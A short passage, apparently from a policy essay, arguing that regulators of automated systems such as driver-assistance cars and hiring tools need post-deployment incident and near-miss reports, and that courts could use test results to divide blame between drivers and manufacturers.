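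Tests before approval cannot reproduce a year of uneventful use or failures that nobody has foreseen. Regulators would therefore also need reports from systems in use, covering both accidents and cases where a person prevented one. NHTSA's count of crashes in poor visibility left out the prevented accidents. Such reporting costs money, and a small company that uses one hiring tool could not run its own trial, so the provider would have to do most of the testing.

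Courts could also use the results to help juries divide blame between the driver and the manufacturer. If a third of trained, attentive people fail to stop a car from hitting an obstacle, the manufacturer could have predicted that other drivers would fail too.
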